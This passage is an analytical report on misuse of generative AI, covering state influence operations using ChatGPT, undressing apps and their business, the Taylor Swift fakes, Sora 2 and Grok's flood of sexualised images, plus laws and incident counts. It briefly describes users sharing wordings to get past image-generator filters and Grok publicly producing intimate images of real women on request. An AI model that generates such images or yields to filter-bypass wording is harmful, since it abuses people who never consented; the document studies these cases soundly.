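OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's material spreads but not whether it changes anyone's mind. A category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a category 4 campaign reaches mainstream media.

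The February cases covered most of that range. In the Takaichi campaign, the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and the most popular meme on an art-sharing site had 108. One of the user's reports counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Audience size is a poor measure of harm here, however, because much of the wider effort aimed to frighten particular dissidents, which doesn't require a large audience. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary of one critic and posed as American immigration officials to threaten another.

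The Russian network Rybar already had a large audience when its users turned to ChatGPT for posts and translations. In one batch of seven tweets written from a single prompt, a tweet posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. Since the tweets were generated together, the accounts' existing audiences probably made most of the difference. OpenAI put the operation at the top of category 3.

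Another user, probably in Russia and working for a Russian-speaking manager, wrote articles for African news sites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched a law student's in St Petersburg. One of the related Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it. The articles were more successful than the pages because real news outlets published them, which placed the operation in the lower part of category 4.

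The Chinese contractor followed in June. Its staff posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They also asked the model for insults aimed at a well-known dissident, which it refused to write. The contractor's accounts and those of the "water army" drew almost no response, and OpenAI rated the activity category 1. OpenAI could not explain why Chinese operators had used an American model when Chinese open-weight models were available.

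In the August case, the users, very probably in Russia, wrote social media posts for the International Burke Institute, an invented think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. One article called Germany's former coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after a Russian word for traffic light, which suggested machine translation from a Slavic language. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list, and none of them had heard of the institute. The posts had few readers, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower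 end of category 3.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October, describes its most successful state-linked case so far. Russian operators ran a real research organisation in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The organisation presented itself as a centre for studying the Indian diaspora, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Its local staff did genuine research and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The local staff fit none of the three types, because they did not intend to misuse anything. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the operators discussed wages, hiring and dismissals with ChatGPT, from which OpenAI inferred that they controlled the centre.

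The operators spread false stories about Ukraine and forged recordings, including one in which a Bolivian water official seemed to predict a shutdown of supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI rated the operation category 5, the first time it had given an operation that rating.

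That rating applies to the whole operation and is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT contributed. The operators mostly used the model to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their superior may have received a more flattering account than the facts supported.

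An Iranian operation disclosed at the same time depended more directly on AI. Its users used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft letters to editors under seven false names. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets ran almost 100 of the articles. Johnson reports that the articles often attracted little reaction. OpenAI rated the articles category 4 and the operation's social media comments category 2. It thought the work looked commercial but could not identify the company or the client.

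Among 30 operations that OpenAI had exposed since 2024, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Generated text made such placements easier by hiding bad English and saving hours of writing, but it did not supply the audience.

### Late, or only seen late?

States were probably late to use new generative models for propaganda. Forum users misused Stable Diffusion and ElevenLabs within about a week of release. The earliest known state-linked cases in which the model can be dated came months or years after its release, although investigators were already watching those networks. Some of the operators seem to have been learning basic skills. In a case from February 2026, users probably based in China described themselves as novices and asked ChatGPT for simple instructions on installing live face-swapping software. OpenAI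 suspected that they were trying to recruit American officials but could not confirm it. Hobbyists had been swapping faces in recorded video since 2017.

State hackers probably began using models for research, translation and programming well before the public learned of it. Microsoft wrote in February 2024 that one of the Chinese groups had been experimenting with language models throughout 2023. If that is literally true, the group started within weeks of ChatGPT's release, almost as soon as the criminals who posted their programs in December 2022. The public learned of the criminals in January 2023 and of the Chinese group 13 months later. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese operator who had used Claude for nine months against important Vietnamese organisations. That campaign had probably begun well before the extortion of 17 organisations that Anthropic disclosed in the same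 report.

State use of local models is even harder to date. The reports on the Takaichi campaign and similar work named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among the models tried, but OpenAI could not confirm that they were used. According to Otto's account of Anthropic's September 2026 report, two Chinese AI companies had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One request included surveillance footage of a tracked person, uploaded by a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Anthropic saw the footage only because one of those companies had deceived its customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that more and more of the users it detected were using several models, so each provider may have only part of the record.

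None of this shows that a state was first to misuse any of the major image or voice models. 4chan users misused Stable Diffusion so soon after it became available that a state would have needed early access or very quick staff to do so first. The answer is less certain for language models, because several governments were experimenting with GPT-2 in 2019 and nobody has published what they did with it.

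Providers could settle part of the question by publishing when misuse by a state-linked account began, as well as when they banned the account. OpenAI could check any surviving GPT-3 records, which would go back to June 2020, against accounts and addresses that investigators have since linked to states. An earliest match from 2023 would support the view that states came late to hosted models, while one from 2020 would overturn it.

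Researchers could use archived propaganda to test for early use without relying on the providers. They could search Russian, Chinese and Iranian posts from 2019 to 2022 for the sudden changes in style and volume that marked DCWeekly's switch to GPT-3. They would need comparison text from networks known to employ human writers, since a new manager or contractor can also change the style. A clear break soon after GPT-2's release, together with leftover prompts, would be good evidence of early use. Breaks clustered in 2023 and later would make the case for late adoption much stronger.

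For private use of open-weight models, the best evidence would be dated internal documents, such as contracts, budgets, training manuals and logs from seized computers. A 2020 contract for an automated writing system would show that a state had planned to use one, and output logs would show that it did. A 2024 manual introducing staff to language models would suggest that that office, at least, had not used them earlier. Such papers sometimes leak, as in Dougan's case, but those reached the press a year after DCWeekly's first known use of GPT-3.

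## Undressing apps and mass-market image tools, 2023 to 2026

Unlike intelligence agencies, people who run undressing apps have to advertise, so outsiders can observe much of the trade. DeepNude showed in 2019 that people would pay for fake nudes, and some websites claim to have sold such images since 2018, according to an article from USENIX, an association of computing researchers.

In *A Revealing Picture*, a study for Graphika, Lakatos (2023) described how fake nudes had gone from custom work on niche forums to an automated online business. He identified 34 providers and found that spam links to their services on Reddit, X and other platforms had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of 2023. He thought the main cause was open-weight image models, which could now produce photorealistic fakes cheaply. Businesses were selling this capability about a year after hobbyists had taken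 up Stable Diffusion.

A man who wanted one fake picture of a colleague could run a model himself, or post her photograph on a forum and hope a volunteer would make it. Lakatos points out that running a model takes time and sometimes money. A website runs the model for its customer, who only has to supply the photograph and pay.

### Who keeps the sites running

In a 2026 study, Ding and colleagues sorted the technologies behind fake nudes into 11 categories with five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people find them, keeping the services online and collecting the money. Many of the companies involved are well known and also serve millions of legitimate customers.

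Ding and colleagues note that undressing sites say they use generative AI but do not specify which model. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found at least two leading sites sending customers' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. For most sites, outsiders cannot work out how soon after a model's release the operators began using it.

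More is known about hosting and payment. Mantzarlis and Lakatos reviewed 85 undressing sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception (Mantzarlis, 2025, *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, hid the nature of its sales from payment companies by routing customers through other websites, according to a researcher quoted in CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*. It also concealed its owners, but Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked it and three other large sites to the same loose network.

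The operators advertise much as other online shops do. Patane, in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, describes services that sell credits called "gems" or "desires" and pay commission to anyone who brings in customers. One claims its partners have earned $2.6 million this way, a figure Patane could not verify. He also tracked about 45,000 probably automated accounts on X that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for a single service in 11 months. The busiest accounts got almost no response, so the size of the network is a poor guide to how many customers it brought in. Paid advertising on Facebook and Instagram may have worked better. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 such adverts in 2025, although Meta's rules prohibited them.

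App stores and search engines bring in customers too. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs, according to Ding and colleagues. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. By June 2026, searches of either store no longer returned apps that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) had found earlier.

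Some sites use politicians' names to attract visitors. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members had a manipulated picture online at the time. For 22, a website had built a page that put the member's biography or portrait beside links to undressing tools. Such pages are insulting and encourage abuse, but they don't prove that anyone has made a fake of the member.

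### Visitors and money

| Date | Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Unique visitors to 34 services | Over 24 million | Lakatos, from the traffic analyst Similarweb |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites | Over 10 million | Indicator, from its list of tracked sites |
| October 2026 | Visits to the most popular sites | Over 38 million | Mantzarlis, from Similarweb |
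| 2025 | Yearly revenue of undressing websites | Up to $36 million | Mantzarlis, from traffic and prices |
| Early 2026 | Revenue of undressing apps in two stores | $117 million | Tech Transparency Project, cited by Ding and colleagues |

These figures do not form a trend, because some count visitors and others count visits. One person can make many visits, so the 24 million visitors in 2023 may represent more use than the 38 million visits in 2026. The rise between the last two Octobers is large enough to suggest real growth, but the lists of leading sites may differ between the two months.

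The $36 million figure is the top of a wide range. Wired's report on the analysis gives $2.6 million to $18.4 million for 18 sites over six months. The analysts calculated this from subscription prices, the traffic that sites sent to payment companies and an assumed share of visitors who bought something. Doubling the range gives roughly $5 million to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite the estimate as "over $36 million", which presents the upper limit as a minimum. Even the low figure is more than a hundred times what Civitai's users offered in bounties.

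The app-store total is harder to interpret. People had downloaded those apps more than 705 million times, which works out at about 17 cents of revenue per download. Many of the apps probably had other uses, such as trying out a new hairstyle, and the total does not separate people who wanted those from people who wanted fake nudes.

### Schoolchildren as customers

Indicator reports that in 2023 girls in at least nine countries, including Brazil and Singapore, discovered that male classmates had used AI to make fake nudes of them. One of the first cases to attract international attention came that September in Almendralejo, a town in western Spain, where boys had circulated fake nudes of more than 20 girls. The boys had reportedly used Clothoff, an undressing app with a stated minimum age of 18. In 2024 a juvenile court put 15 children on probation for a year.

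A 2026 report cited by Ding and colleagues put the number affected worldwide at nearly 90 schools and about 600 students. Surveys suggest the true number is far higher. In a survey by Thorn, an American child-protection group, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, or about a million teenagers according to Indicator's *Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery*. In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that someone had made a fake nude of them while they were minors. UNICEF estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been affected, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*.

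The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between 6% and 20% does not mean the problem is three times as common in Spain. Targets can also report only those pictures they know about. But even if Thorn's figure were ten times too high, it would still imply about 100,000 American teenagers, compared with 600 recorded students worldwide. School cases usually reach the public record only if a family goes to the police or the press.

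There is much less evidence about the people who make the pictures. In Thorn's survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, 2% admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. That is about two dozen people, too few to describe offenders in general, and others may have preferred not to say. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue studied requests and discussions online. It found that people were motivated by sexual gratification and voyeurism, but considered control and power more fundamental, and often saw people post the pictures publicly to humiliate the woman. People who keep the pictures to themselves may care less about humiliating someone, so this probably overstates how common that motive is among all customers.

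A schoolboy who pays for a fake nude of a classmate is both a lone misuser and a customer of a commercial one. He chooses the girl, supplies her photograph and decides who sees the result, so he has deliberately used a generative model to harm her. The operator doesn't know her name, but he built the service for this purpose and takes a payment each time. Both count as misusers, because the boy picked the victim and the operator made the abuse easy enough for a child.

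The operator of an undressing app misuses the underlying model by setting it up to undress strangers in photos, before any schoolboy can become his customer. The boy may still be the first to appear in a public record, because his victim knows him and his school can punish him. School cases can therefore make a commercial trade look like the work of individual teenagers.

### The Taylor Swift images

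The most widely seen fakes of early 2024 probably came from Microsoft's image generator, which, unlike undressing sites, was not intended to produce sexual images of real people. The fakes were sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift that began to spread on X, formerly Twitter, on 24 January. One post had more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours.

404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members made and shared abusive images of women. Members recommended Designer, a free Microsoft tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and exchanged wordings that got past its filters. Graphika traced the pictures back to 4chan, where users had made a game of getting past the filters of commercial image generators. The evidence for these communities' involvement is stronger than the evidence that Designer was used, because Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit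 images, though it strengthened Designer's filters within days.

Others had misused DALL-E 3 before whoever made the pictures did. Microsoft added the model to its free Bing image generator in early October 2023, and within about a week 404 Media reported that 4chan users were mass-producing racist pictures with it. 4chan users had taken about as long to misuse Stable Diffusion, so hosting and filters did not slow them down much. Hosting did let Microsoft change the filters afterwards, which Stability AI could not do.

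Microsoft may also have had a warning from one of its own engineers, Shane Jones, who said he had reported a weakness in DALL-E 3's safeguards in December 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI both replied that his method did not get past their filters. If they were right, his warning concerned a different flaw, though he correctly predicted the kind of abuse.

### Sora 2's first days

OpenAI anticipated fakes of living people when it released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025. The model came with a social app, which was at first available only by invitation in the United States and Canada. People could record their own face and voice and choose who was allowed to use them, and the app was supposed to block videos of other living public figures.

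The rules were looser for dead people than for living ones. Within a week, users had made so many clips of deceased celebrities that Zelda Williams, the actor Robin Williams's daughter, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King at his estate's request, after users had made what the company called "disrespectful depictions". Other early users produced realistic scenes of violence and racism. About a week after the launch, 404 Media found tools for removing the app's watermark.

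Much of what people made in those first days was not misuse as defined here. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had let everyone use his likeness, so a clip of him shoplifting was a joke made with his permission. Videos of famous cartoon characters raised questions of copyright more than of harm to a person. The clips of Robin Williams and King are stronger candidates for misuse, because they distressed living relatives who had not consented. Their makers seem to have been ordinary users who wanted a laugh or an audience. They did not need to bypass a safeguard, because OpenAI had chosen to allow depictions of the dead.

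### Grok on X

The largest burst of such abuse on a mainstream product came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, which Musk also owns, anyone can mention Grok in a reply and get a public answer. In May 2025, more than seven months before misuse of Grok's image tools became a scandal, 404 Media reported that men were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was answering with pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis.

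On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter a photograph on the site with one click. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading a fake nude had previously taken four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it elsewhere. On X the tool and the photograph were already in the same place, and Grok published the result itself, often directly beneath the woman's own post.

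Nobody has identified who started the trend. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thought it began with adult performers who asked Grok to alter their own pictures for publicity, and that other users then made the same requests about women who had not agreed. If so, the first requests in the December wave were harmless and the misuse began with imitators. Musk joined in early. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that he reposted pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. Some of the activity was organised, with thousands of people belonging to a Telegram channel devoted to getting round Grok's restrictions.

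#### Counting the images

The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which used AI to classify a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applied to all 4.6 million, that rate gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children.

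A random sample of that size is more than large enough to estimate the larger figure. The estimate for children is rougher because it is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and classifier errors would add to that uncertainty.

The CCDH's figure of 3 million is a count of sexualised images, not of victims or of images made without consent. The group counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, among other things. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not look at the prompts, so its total includes images of people who never existed and images that people had requested of themselves.

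The New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The CCDH's figure for women was almost 2 million over 11 days, or about 180,000 a day, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The two figures are close enough that the volume is not in serious doubt, but neither shows how much of it was abuse.

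#### How xAI and governments responded

X first put the responsibility on its users, with its safety team announcing at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January the company limited Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers. A similar rule had driven away many of ElevenLabs' trolls in 2023. But Ding and colleagues note that people who did not pay could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app. On 14 January X added technical limits on undressing real people and blocked the feature where such images were illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

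Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. In January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission also opened an investigation, under its law on online platforms. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store.

The abuse continued after these limits. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, beginning five weeks after the last restriction. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. The researchers used an AI model to find conversations in which Grok had complied with a request for an intimate image of a real person. The model flagged 2,643, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, about 3%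 of the conversations with images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

Comparing this 3% with the CCDH's 65% can't show that the restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues counted only requests about real people, while the CCDH counted any sexualised picture. The 3% could also be too low, because X or the users may have been more likely to delete abusive images than harmless ones. If all the conversations with missing images were abusive, the share would be just under 6%.

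The confirmed cases came from 839 users. Most made one such request, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. The company could see every request on its site and suspend the accounts. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. The researchers' software classed 23% as private individuals, but that figure is very unreliable because the software assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

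#### A developer on both sides

In threat models, the developer usually wants to prevent abuse and an outsider wants to commit it. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 and Microsoft's efforts to stop 4chan users from abusing Designer both fit this pattern. Grok does not, but it also differs from DeepNude, because its image editor had many innocent uses and its owner said he opposed the illegal ones.

Grok's users got pictures of strangers in bikinis by using a button that X had just given them, in the way its design made easiest. They did not have to break in, find leaked weights or work out a clever prompt. The company could see the pictures because Grok posted them on the company's own site, and reports from the previous May had already shown what some users would ask for.

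AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* criticises X for blaming its users' prompts. X was partly right, since each user chose a target, and Ding and colleagues note that people have also used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. But those chatbots return the picture privately to the person who asked, while X chose to combine a permissive image editor with automatic publication.

Under the definition used here, the misusers were the people who made the requests, most of them apparently individuals with only an X account. xAI supplied the means and then responded slowly, which is a different kind of failure from deliberate misuse. A threat model that listed only hostile outsiders would not have covered this failure, because the most important factor in the risk was how the company had built the product.

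### Bans and takedown rules

Early laws mostly dealt with individuals and with the sites where pictures appear. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required American platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, and Shultz and colleagues describe a similar deadline in Britain. Such rules help only after someone has made and posted the picture. Ding and colleagues found that only five of the 63 American state laws they read on the subject explicitly applied to technology companies. In effect, most states treated the customer, not the operator, as the misuser. In May 2026 Minnesota instead prohibited anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to undress others in images.

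The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers also may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such material. The law can therefore apply to general products like Grok as well as dedicated undressing sites. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

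On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still open in Germany and Italy. The tenth was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Most of the sites relied on customers ticking a box to confirm that the person in the photograph had consented. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a picture of a nonexistent woman. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude for free.

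The test is limited because the ban protects identifiable people. Undressing an invented woman may not break it, and a site could claim that it would have refused to undress a real one. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or letting testers use pictures that volunteers have donated for testing. One day was also too short to judge enforcement. By then, the European Commission had sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such tools from spreading, which puts pressure on companies with more to lose than an anonymous website.

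The ban will be hardest to apply to models that anyone can download or run on a public platform. The Next Web reports that the research group AI Forensics audited user-published image tools on Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Few of these tools are advertised as undressing apps, and removing one leaves its underlying model available to other operators.

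## What counts of incidents show and miss

In 2019, Ajder and colleagues found that 96% of the deepfake videos they counted were pornographic. Grok alone produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, which suggests that sexual fakes still dominate misuse. But when Google researchers counted press reports of misuse from 2023 and early 2024, the largest category was political. Both results can be right, because press reports cover only the misuse that reaches the news, not everything people make. Neither kind of count was designed to find out who misused a model first.

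### 191 cases from the press

Marchal and colleagues worked for Google DeepMind, Jigsaw (a Google unit that studies online threats) and Google.org (the company's charitable arm). Google sells generative models, so it has an interest in how people rank their dangers.

To find cases, the researchers used a proprietary monitoring tool that gathered material from social media, blogs and news sites, and also searched by hand for articles published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024. Their search terms were in English and combined names such as GPT and Stable Diffusion with words such as "abuse", "fake" and "victim". After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they had 191.

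Two of the researchers read each report separately and discussed any disagreements. They recorded the tactics in each case, such as impersonating a real person or inventing evidence. A case could have several tactics but only one main goal, which the researchers often had to guess from context.

| Goal | Tactic-and-goal pairings | Share of 249 pairings | Possible number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
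| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 20 to 66 |
| Profit | 51 | 20.5% | 14 to 51 |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 22 to 45 |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | 11 to 37 |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | 8 to 16 |
| Nine others | 34 | 13.7% | 20 to 34 |

These percentages are shares of pairings of a goal with a tactic, although the study's text describes them as shares of cases. A case in which someone used both impersonation and invented evidence to sway voters counts twice in the first row. The 191 cases produced 249 pairings, about 1.3 each, so the percentages are right for cases only if the average number of tactics per case was the same for every goal.

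The last column shows how much this could matter. Impersonation appears 20 times under opinion manipulation, and each must be a different case, so there were between 20 cases of opinion manipulation and 66, the number if each case had only one tactic. Fraud could therefore have been more common. The extremes are unlikely, though, and at the average of 1.3 tactics per case there would be about 51 cases of opinion manipulation and 35 of fraud. Opinion manipulation was probably more common, but the published table doesn't prove it.

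The research row consists of tests and demonstrations, which don't count as misuse under the definition used here. Without them, opinion manipulation rises to 31% of the pairings, profit to 24%, fraud to 21% and harassment to 7.5%.

Marchal and colleagues also concluded that most misuse took little technical skill. Nearly nine in ten pairings involved a model's ordinary abilities, such as copying a voice. Only 30 involved an attack on a model, and 28 of those were research. This is good evidence that the reported misusers rarely needed to attack a model. But the tables don't measure skill, and a technically simple crime can still take organisation. In one case, fraudsters imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and got $25 million. Skilled, covert operations are also the least likely to reach the press.

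### What a goal says about the person

The researchers noted who was responsible where the reports made this clear, but they did not publish a count of actors. Readers can only infer the actor from the goal, which is much more reliable for some goals than others.

Fraud is the easiest category to link to a type of actor, since almost anyone who commits it is a criminal, though the table doesn't distinguish lone swindlers from gangs. The profit category covers individuals and small companies that mass-produced articles and books, as well as people who sold fake nudes. The harassment cases included pupils who bullied classmates.

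Opinion manipulation is the hardest category to interpret. It includes state-sponsored propaganda, but also election material from party staff in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, and made-up positive news stories on the campaign website of a Philadelphia sheriff, whose team had hired consultants. The category's 66 pairings are therefore not a count of state operations, and citing them as support for the old fear of foreign propagandists reads too much into them. Marchal and colleagues classed opinion manipulation, profit and three smaller goals as not inherently adversarial, and these five goals account for 53% of all pairings.

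### Why the census and the study disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the categories. Pornography was a type of video in the 2019 census, but sexual imagery is a tactic in the 2024 study, so its cases are spread across several goals in the study's table. Of 31 pairings that involve sexual images of adults or children, 13 are under profit, 12 under harassment, three under child abuse, two under fraud and one under opinion manipulation. None of the study's 16 goals is sexual gratification, so the case of a man who makes a fake nude for himself has no obvious place in the table.

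Together, those 31 pairings are only 12% of the total. The census covered only video, whereas the study also included text, sound and still pictures, so a fairer comparison would use video alone. Another table in the study pairs tactics with media. In that table, sexual imagery accounts for 13% of all pairings and 26% of those involving video, which is still far below 96%.

The unit of counting probably explains most of the remaining gap. A website with 13,000 pornographic videos may lead to one news story, and so may a single faked clip of a candidate. If 96 of every 100 fakes online are sexual, as in the census, but only one reported case in eight is, then the average non-sexual fake is about 170 times as likely as the average sexual one to become a case of its own. A ratio that large is plausible because newspapers don't report each video of the same actress separately.

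The figure of 170 is only illustrative, because it comes from comparing a 2019 census with press reports from 2023 and 2024, and the mix of fakes may have changed in between. The census's search method also favoured pornography. Counting files is still the better way to learn what people mostly make with these models. Counting press reports is better for learning how many different schemes people have tried, as long as they are the kind reporters notice.

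### The 821 attacks of 2026

A more recent analysis shows the same effect within a single dataset. It was first published by Resemble AI, a Californian company that sells both synthetic voices and deepfake detection software. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* and Begeek's *Grok* (2026) both reported it in August 2026. In *The Deepfake Watchlist*, Ahmed (2026), the company's chief executive, identifies the source as its midyear threat report.

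PYMNTS's *Resemble AI Raises $13 Million to Tackle ‘Deepfake Crisis’* quotes the company citing fraud losses as a reason organisations need protection. A Biometric Update article lists Google's AI Future Fund and Okta Ventures among the investors in what appears to be Resemble AI's round. A separate Biometric Update article, *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation*, describes figures from a competitor. Large numbers help such companies sell their products, which is a reason to check the numbers but not to dismiss them.

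Resemble AI's staff identified 821 separate attacks in 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026. The attacks involved at least 15,736 victims and about 3.46 million files. Sexual images of adults or children featured in 137 of the attacks, or one in six. Grok accounted for 87% of the files that could be counted and traced to a particular tool.

Riverfront Times links that 87% to Grok's 11-day burst of sexualised images around New Year, three days of which were in 2025. The figures are consistent with this, since the estimated 3 million images are 87% of 3.46 million. If that is where the figure comes from, a single episode, which might count as one attack among 821, supplied 87% of the files. The figure would also share the weaknesses of the 3 million estimate, which is not a count of abusive images.

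Sexual images were involved in a sixth of the attacks but probably made up most of the files. The figures show that Grok was linked to most of the traceable files. They don't show that it was linked to most of the attacks, which is what the Tom's Guide headline says.

Resemble AI's earlier totals are hard to reconcile. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) gives 2,031 "unique" incidents for three months, but *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) gives 1,567 for the whole year, drawn from 3,253 reported incidents. The most likely explanation is that the quarterly figure included many duplicates. The annual report puts total losses at $1.28 billion, but its figures for consumer and corporate fraud add up to about $1.41 billion.

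Some incidents in the quarterly report were not misuse in the sense used here. In one, a police department asked ChatGPT to add its logo to a photograph of seized drugs and accidentally altered the evidence. In another, someone made a picture of a flooded television studio to warn people about scams.

A low count can be hard to interpret, as with corporate fraud. The midyear analysis found only 15 attacks on companies, 14 of them covered by a single outlet. Resemble AI thinks companies are keeping quiet to protect their reputations, which is plausible, since a firm that loses money this way has little to gain from publicity. But the count would also be low if such frauds had become rarer, and we can't tell from press reports which explanation is right.

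### Other current counts

Resemble AI's continuously updated *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* held about 2,400 incidents in late September 2026. The largest category was damage to brands and reputations, with 773 incidents. Political disinformation had 461, more than either intimate images of adults (273) or child sexual abuse material (244). But the two sexual categories total 517 when combined, so which problem seems bigger depends on how the incidents are categorized.

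IdentifAI, another company that sells detection, identified 3,165 deepfake incidents in March 2026, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Resemble AI's 821 over six months is about 137 a month, so IdentifAI's monthly count is about 23 times as high. The two companies must define an incident differently. Nearly a third of the 10,000 incidents IdentifAI has collected since 2020 come from March 2026, so a change in how it searched might explain some of the rise.

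*Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports a narrower count by Surfshark, which sells privacy software. Surfshark found 235 election deepfakes in press reports from 46 countries. The earliest were in India and the United States in 2020, two years after Rebecca Crootof bet that one would appear within months. The United States accounts for 37% of the cases, but it is impossible to say how much of that share reflects American campaigns and how much reflects coverage by American reporters.

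A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database and doesn't sell detection services. The database held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025 (VCU, 2025), including failures unrelated to generative models, such as car crashes. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 to support the work. In 2026 the database also began seeking sponsors among companies that help others manage AI risks, and offered them direct input into its development. The OECD, which runs the main automated monitor, gets most of its money from member governments.

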